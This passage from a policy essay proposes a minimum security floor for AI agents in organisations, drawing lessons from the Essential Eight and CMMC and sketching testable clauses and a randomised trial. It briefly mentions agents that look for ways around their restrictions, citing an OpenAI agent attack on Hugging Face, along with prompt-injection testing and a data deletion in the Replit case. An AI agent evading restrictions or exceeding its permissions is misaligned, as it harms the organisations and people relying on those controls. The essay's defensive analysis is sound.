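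Partial coverage protects much better against accidental errors than against attackers. If a company has 200 similar agents and puts spending limits on 180 of them, the limits will cover about 90% of accidental overpayments, because accidents are about equally likely with any of the agents. An attacker, however, can look for the 20 without limits. One gap may also be enough for an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

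### Keeping controls working

The older studies also found that how well an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. For example, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites a study of ransomware victims in which having backups made no statistical difference to whether a firm paid the ransom. Of the firms able to recover their data, 65% paid, compared with 84% of those that couldn't. The second result is close to a tautology, as Woods and Seymour note, but together the two results suggest that many firms had backups they couldn't use.

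Controls decay because the organisation's systems change and attackers learn. Both happen with agents too, probably faster. Staff can give an agent a new tool in minutes and forget to remove it when the project ends. A model can also become less safe without changing, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they tested the same models against successively better attackers. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries in 76% of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. A test result could be badly out of date within six months, so a yearly certificate for resistance to prompt injection would mean little for much of the year.

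The improvement between Anthropic's last two Opus models suggests that replacing the model helps. But unlike a patch that leaves everything else unchanged, a new model may use the same tools in ways that nobody tested, so the organisation has to check the agent's limits again after each change.

David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so an organisation that monitors for failed tool calls might catch them early. This is sensible advice, but attackers can often practise elsewhere because anyone can rent most commercial models. An attack that works on a rented copy may succeed against a company's agent on the first try. A spending limit in the bank's software doesn't weaken when attackers get a better model, although somebody still has to apply it to each new account the agent can pay from.

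## Which failures of minimum lists carry over, and how a floor could be written against them

Older control lists have failed in eight main ways, and a floor for AI agents could fail in all eight. Some failures would probably be worse with agents, because staff can start a new agent in minutes and suppliers replace models every few months. Others might be milder, because software can check an agent's settings every day.

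### False and mistaken answers

The logistics company LOGZONE had US Navy contracts that required it to implement 110 security controls. In October 2021 it gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors later scored it −170, on a scale that runs down to −203. The company agreed to pay $507,144 without admitting liability, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* describes the claims as allegations only.

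Other contractors may be mistaken about their scores. In a survey of 302 defence contractors, the average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were very confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65% (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). In another survey, 80% of the organisations with the weakest compliance scores were confident that their scores would survive a review (SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*). Companies that sell help with compliance ran both surveys and had an interest in such results.

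Organisations could easily make honest mistakes with agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, cites a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Such an organisation can't reliably tell whether a person approved a payment.

A floor could counter false answers with random tests and a penalty large enough that lying doesn't pay:

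chance of a test × penalty > money saved by not complying

If ignoring the floor saves a firm £20,000 a year and an inspector tests 5% of firms, the penalty must exceed £400,000 to deter it. Testing 20% of firms lowers that to £100,000, which a small firm is more likely to survive. Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, so the floor should also require a test before an agent goes live. But tests cost money, and the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small contractor about $102,000, including the contractor's own preparation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

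### Adoption on paper

In 2013, Target's security software raised alerts, but staff did not act on them. With agents, the equivalent would be an approver who clicks "yes" to everything, or a written instruction telling the agent not to make payments. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that such instructions make bad actions less likely but do not strictly enforce anything.

A rule could make the test with planted wrong requests a regular drill. For example, each approver could get 20 of them a quarter, mixed in with the real ones, and have to reject at least 18. An approver who catches 95% of them would pass about 92% of the time, while one who catches half would almost never pass. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the planted requests would take ten minutes a quarter. Building the drill safely would take more work, because a planted payment must not go through if somebody approves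 it. The drill also tests only whether approvers notice obvious errors, not whether they would catch a careful fraud.

### Controls on only some systems

The manufacturer in the Travelers lawsuit allegedly had MFA on its firewall but not on its server, as the law firm Browne Jacobson notes. Such partial coverage would probably be worse with agents, because a company's list of servers changes slowly, whereas employees can start new agents quickly and some agents create other agents.

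The best counter is to block anything unlisted. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for companies, software checks each action an agent tries to take and blocks any that no policy covers. This software must be in place on every path through which an agent can act before any agent starts, because a company that started its agents first could run them for months without checks.

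A checkpoint like this slows down experiments, and if it breaks, every agent stops. Staff who find it too slow may use personal accounts, which it can't monitor.

Coverage scores can also penalise organisations for searching thoroughly. ASD scans Australian government servers every quarter. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with effective website encryption fell by three percentage points, mostly because ASD had found additional servers with poor encryption. Suppose a company has controls on 90 of its 100 known agents, giving it 90% coverage. If it finds 20 more agents and only five have the controls, coverage falls to 79%, although nothing has become less safe. A rule could give newly found agents 30 days to comply before they count in the score, but a dishonest firm could repeatedly report the same agents as newly found.

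### A list that ages or tightens too fast

When ASD tightened the Essential Eight, agencies seemed to do worse although their security had not deteriorated. A floor for AI agents would face more pressure for updates, because attackers' methods and the models change quickly. But a regulator that updated it every few months would leave organisations permanently behind the current requirements.

A floor could put stable requirements, such as limits on payments, in the main rule and technical details in an annex. The regulator would update the annex once a year with a year's notice, except when attackers are already exploiting a gap, and would publish results under both versions during the changeover. ASD is doing something similar by keeping the Essential Eight available alongside its successor. The drawback is that attackers may know about an outdated requirement for up to two years before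 it changes.

Organisations change their agents too. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends treating a new prompt or policy like any other change to a live system, with a risk assessment and monitoring for weakened security. A floor could require a new test after each such change, but this is realistic only for tests that software can run. For a company that makes 50 changes a year, a one-day manual test would take 50 working days, while a ten-minute automatic test would take a little over eight hours in total.

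### Old systems that can't comply

Old technology made it harder for many Australian government bodies to implement the Essential Eight. An AI agent may face the same obstacle if it has to use an old accounting program that accepts only one permanent, shared password.

This failure should be milder with agents, at least for now. A department can't easily switch off its old payroll system, but it can have people do payroll instead of an agent, as long as it still has staff who know how.

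The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says organisations should regularly review exceptions and the controls that compensate for them. A floor could be stricter by making every exception expire after a year. During that year, the agent could have read-only access, or work through a separate program that holds the password and never shows it to the agent. When the exception expired, the company would have to replace the old system or stop using the agent there, even if the substitute control had worked well.

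### The minimum as the finish line

ASD calls the Essential Eight a minimum and warns that "it will not mitigate all cyberthreats". It is harder to show that meeting a minimum leads organisations to stop there. The best hint is that break-ins at American hospitals fell after the hospitals declared that they met a security measure, but did not fall further the next year.

A company whose agents meet the floor might treat that as permission to use them for high-risk tasks, against the security agencies' advice. A rule could require the company to write down the most that each agent could lose or damage in a day, and to name the manager who accepts that risk. It could also bar the company from using compliance as a complete defence if a customer sues. But legal protection is one of the more attractive rewards a government can offer for complying, so removing it weakens the incentive. Lower fines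 for firms that passed an outside test would preserve some of that incentive.

### Certificates that attract the careless

Careful firms are often more likely to seek a certificate, but when one is easy to get, careless firms can be the more likely seekers. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a website safety service. Of the sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained after he adjusted for traffic and, roughly, for type of site. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman blames certifiers that check too little, because dubious sites then seek the seal to look respectable.

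TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Both could be right, since TRUSTe checked privacy practices while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Under a compulsory floor, organisations must certify but can still choose their assessor. Suppliers of agents can also buy optional badges, and a careless supplier may need one most. A regulator could assign assessors and publish how many applicants each one fails and how many incidents the organisations it certifies later have. Organisations could then no longer choose a cheaper assessor, and assessors with riskier clients would look worse than they are unless the regulator adjusted for client risk.

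### Incidents that nobody reports

Most Australian government bodies report fewer than half of their cyber incidents to ASD, and the reporting rule leaves a lot to their judgement. Under-reporting would probably be worse with agents, because a payment made by a misled agent looks like ordinary work.

A floor could define reportable events by what happened rather than by cause or seriousness, and require firms to report every quarter, even when they have had no such events. It could waive penalties for incidents that firms report on time and penalise firms that hide them. If 10,000 firms each spent two hours a quarter on this, it would take 80,000 hours a year, the work of nearly 50 full-time staff. The regulator would also get many trivial reports unless it set a minimum size, such as £1,000 for wrong payments.

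### What software can check every day

Replacing a yearly inspection with a nightly check cuts the average time before a fault is found from six months to half a day, assuming faults appear at random times. Software can compare the register with the accounts in use, confirm that credentials expire, and attempt forbidden actions from an agent's account. *AAGATE* (2025), a design for governing agents, turns written policies into rules that software enforces. In one example, the system isolates an agent that has misused a tool and withdraws its access.

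This could make false answers and neglected controls much easier to catch than under the older lists. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also wants its certification scheme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

Continuous checks still miss agents that run outside the company's systems, and they can't show whether an agent needs the access it has. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that an agent can take different steps when it repeats a task, so one clean run proves little and the software has to check every action as it happens. If a company reports only what its own software found, the regulator must again trust the company, unless the regulator can test that software too.

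### Fixed controls or outcomes, self-assessment or tests

Fixed controls are easier to understand and inspect, but they go out of date. Required outcomes stay relevant longer and let organisations choose their own methods, but someone has to judge whether an organisation has achieved them. Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society told Information Age that asking whether security works is "a better question but someone has to answer it".

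For agents, a regulator can often avoid the dilemma by specifying the result and the test while leaving the method open. For example, it could require that no agent can pay out more than £2,000 a day without approval, and an inspector could check this by trying to make an agent pay out £2,001 without approval. This approach works less well for results that nobody can test directly, such as resistance to every future prompt injection.

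The Pentagon's experience supports arguments both for and against requiring outside testing. After years of unreliable self-reporting, it developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was due to require outside assessments of many contractors from November 2026. It suspended that phase in July 2026, mainly because of the cost to small businesses. CSIS reports that there were also only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors by late 2025. By late October, the task force reviewing the scheme had set out several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

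Random testing would have been cheaper. CMMC certificates generally last three years, so about a third of covered contractors would need an assessment each year. Testing a random 5% instead would take less than a sixth as many assessments. At the $31,000 that the Pentagon expected assessors to charge, the fees would average about $1,550 per covered firm per year. A random sample of 500 firms would also show the overall failure rate to within about four percentage points. But most firms would go untested in any given year, so customers couldn't treat a firm's compliance as proven. A floor for agents could combine self-assessment and automatic tests for everyone with random outside tests, and reserve compulsory outside tests for the most powerful agents.

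### Tiers, deployers and suppliers

A single floor is simple, but requirements that suit an agent with access to a bank account are excessive for one that searches a staff handbook. The alternative is to set tiers by what an agent can do. Singapore's government technology agency already has a capability-based framework for agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. China's framework instead considers how critical the setting is, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is deployed. A system's intelligence is hard for an inspector to measure, whereas its permissions are on record. A floor with three tiers might look like this:

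- Every agent needs an entry in the register, its own account, logs and incident reporting.
- An agent that can change records or send messages also needs least privilege, isolation and a tested means of stopping it.
- An agent that can make payments, delete live data, change access rights or release confidential data needs all eight controls and an outside test.

Tiers create boundaries that people can exploit. An agent that only reads customer files and another that only sends email could together leak the files, so agents that pass information to each other should count as one agent when tiers are assigned. The tier that companies are required to meet can also rise over time. The Pentagon meant the lowest CMMC level to be enough for most small businesses, but large contractors increasingly demanded the next level from their subcontractors, even for work that did not need it.

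Another choice is whether the duties fall on deployers or on suppliers. A supplier can protect every customer at once by shipping agents with payments disabled and logging enabled, much as Replit promised to separate development databases from live ones. This helps small customers most, because they seldom change default settings. But a supplier can't know which actions a customer's work requires, and an agent built from free software may have no supplier to regulate.

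*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares rules and official frameworks from the EU, India, China and the United States, and finds that none requires each action an agent takes to be authorised. It attributes this gap in the EU to a law that regulates a system and its provider. A sensible division of responsibility would make suppliers responsible for safe defaults and deployers responsible for every permission they add, with the software recording who added it. However, suppliers may then make their defaults so restrictive that customers routinely switch them all off.

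### Small firms and the case for waiting

*The Integrator Advantage* proposes a "minimal" set of 14 governance items for small and medium-sized companies, from a register to a kill switch. A firm with five staff may struggle to keep up even half of them. The US Small Business Administration estimates that CMMC can cost a small firm about $594,000 in total, but much of this pays for security that contractors handling sensitive information should have had since 2017. A floor for agents would be newer, so firms could fairly attribute more of the cost to the rule.

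Small firms could have a simpler way to comply, in which the supplier's test counts for the firm too if the agent's safe defaults are locked on and it has no access to payments or confidential data. Grants are another option, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer some for CMMC. Exempting small firms would be cheapest, but criminals could then use those firms' agents to reach larger customers, much as intruders reached Target through a refrigeration contractor.

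The case for waiting to impose a mandate is fairly strong. Nobody has measured how much any of the eight controls reduces agent incidents, insurers have recorded few claims, and official advice is still changing. Australia is replacing the Essential Eight only four years after making all of it compulsory. Woods and Seymour's doubts about mandates apply more strongly to untested controls. A bad list could also take money from patching and MFA, which might prevent more harm.

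The main argument against waiting for evidence is that organisations have little reason to publish their agent counts or failures, and may not do so unless required to. Permissions are also easier to limit before a company has built its work around them. Firms that would have to pay for a minimum do not always oppose it. In the survey of 302 contractors, 90% favoured a legal minimum for their industry, though firms that have already paid for security benefit when competitors must pay too.

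A government could therefore start with the four duties in the lowest tier, which mostly produce information, and introduce the four protective controls as a trial. If the trial failed, the government could drop those controls and keep the data.

### Three clauses, weak and testable

| Subject | Weak clause | Testable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Organisations must maintain an up-to-date inventory of AI agents. | An organisation's systems must refuse any agent that is not in its register. An agent that another agent creates must share its creator's entry and limits. Every quarter the organisation must draw 60 agents at random from its records of connections to AI models, or check all of them if there are fewer, and report how many are missing from the register. |
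| Approval | Organisations must ensure appropriate human oversight of high-impact actions. | An agent must be technically unable to make a payment, delete live data, change access rights or release confidential data until a named person approves the action in a system that the agent can't alter. The organisation must attempt each of these actions from the agent's account before first use and after every change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. |
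| Reporting | Organisations must promptly report significant AI incidents. | Within 72 hours of discovering it, an organisation must report any unauthorised payment above £1,000, deletion of live data, change to access rights or release of confidential data by an agent or by anyone using an agent's credentials, whatever the cause. It must also report its number of incidents every quarter, including zero. |

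The testable clauses are longer because they close gaps that earlier cases revealed. "Live data" replaces "permanent deletion" to close the loophole in the Replit case, and "whatever the cause" covers prompt injection, which NIST's definition leaves out.

A company could still pass the register check by keeping a poor record of its agents' connections. The approval clause also forbids small automatic payments, which would remove much of the benefit of an invoice agent. A regulator might allow them within a daily limit, though some small losses would follow.

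### A trial of the floor

A fair trial has to count incidents the same way before and after the floor applies. Suppose the floor cuts real incidents from 10 to 7 per 100 organisations, but better logs raise the share of incidents that organisations notice and report from 35% to 50%. Reported incidents then stay at 3.5 per 100 organisations, and the floor wrongly appears to have had no effect.

The regulator should therefore apply the four information duties to everyone at the start: the register, separate identities, logs and incident reporting. After perhaps a year, it would draw lots to decide when each organisation must adopt the four protective controls: least privilege, isolation, human approval and a means of stopping the agent. If 9,000 organisations were split into three equal groups that started a year apart, the regulator could compare 3,000 organisations under the requirement with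 6,000 still waiting in the first year, and 6,000 with 3,000 in the second. A new model or a wave of attacks would affect both groups in each comparison. The trial would not show what the information duties achieve, because they would apply to every organisation from the start.

For a simple comparison of two equal groups over one year, a rough sample size is:

organisations per group ≈ 15.7 × (2 − r) ÷ (b × r²)

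b is the number of reported incidents per organisation per year without the protective controls, and r is the fraction by which the rule reduces that number, so 0.3 means 30% fewer incidents. The 15.7 is based on the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level as the earlier trial example, and already includes a doubling because a few organisations will probably have several incidents each.

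Nobody knows b for agents. ASD responded to 408 reported cyber incidents in 2024–25, when Australia had 194 federal government bodies. That is about 2.1 incidents per body. If one in 20 of those incidents involved an agent, b would be about 0.1. Government bodies may be more attractive targets than ordinary companies, so the table also shows a much lower rate.

| Reported incidents per organisation per year | 15% fall | 30% fall | 50% fall |
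|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 65,000 | 15,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 3,000 | 940 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 | 590 | 190 |

The planned trial of 9,000 organisations would therefore probably detect a 30% fall at a rate of 0.1, but could easily miss a 15% fall. If agent incidents are as rare as in the top row, only a very large trial would detect a fall. The regulator could then use failed tests or blocked actions as an earlier measure, though these are a weaker guide to actual harm.

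The regulator needs deployment figures from each organisation's register as well as its incident reports. Suppose the average covered organisation has 35 agents and 0.07 incidents a year, while the average waiting one has 50 agents and 0.10 incidents. Covered organisations have 30% fewer incidents, but both groups have 0.002 incidents per agent a year. The rule would have reduced incidents only by discouraging the use of agents, which may or may not be worth it.

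Suppliers could also make the floor look less effective than it is. If they change their default settings for everyone when the first group comes under the rule, the organisations still waiting become safer too, which narrows the difference between the groups. A supplier could run its own trial by giving stricter defaults to a random half of its new customers for six months. This would be much cheaper than a national trial and could start without any law, but an outsider would need to count the incidents because the supplier would be testing its own product.
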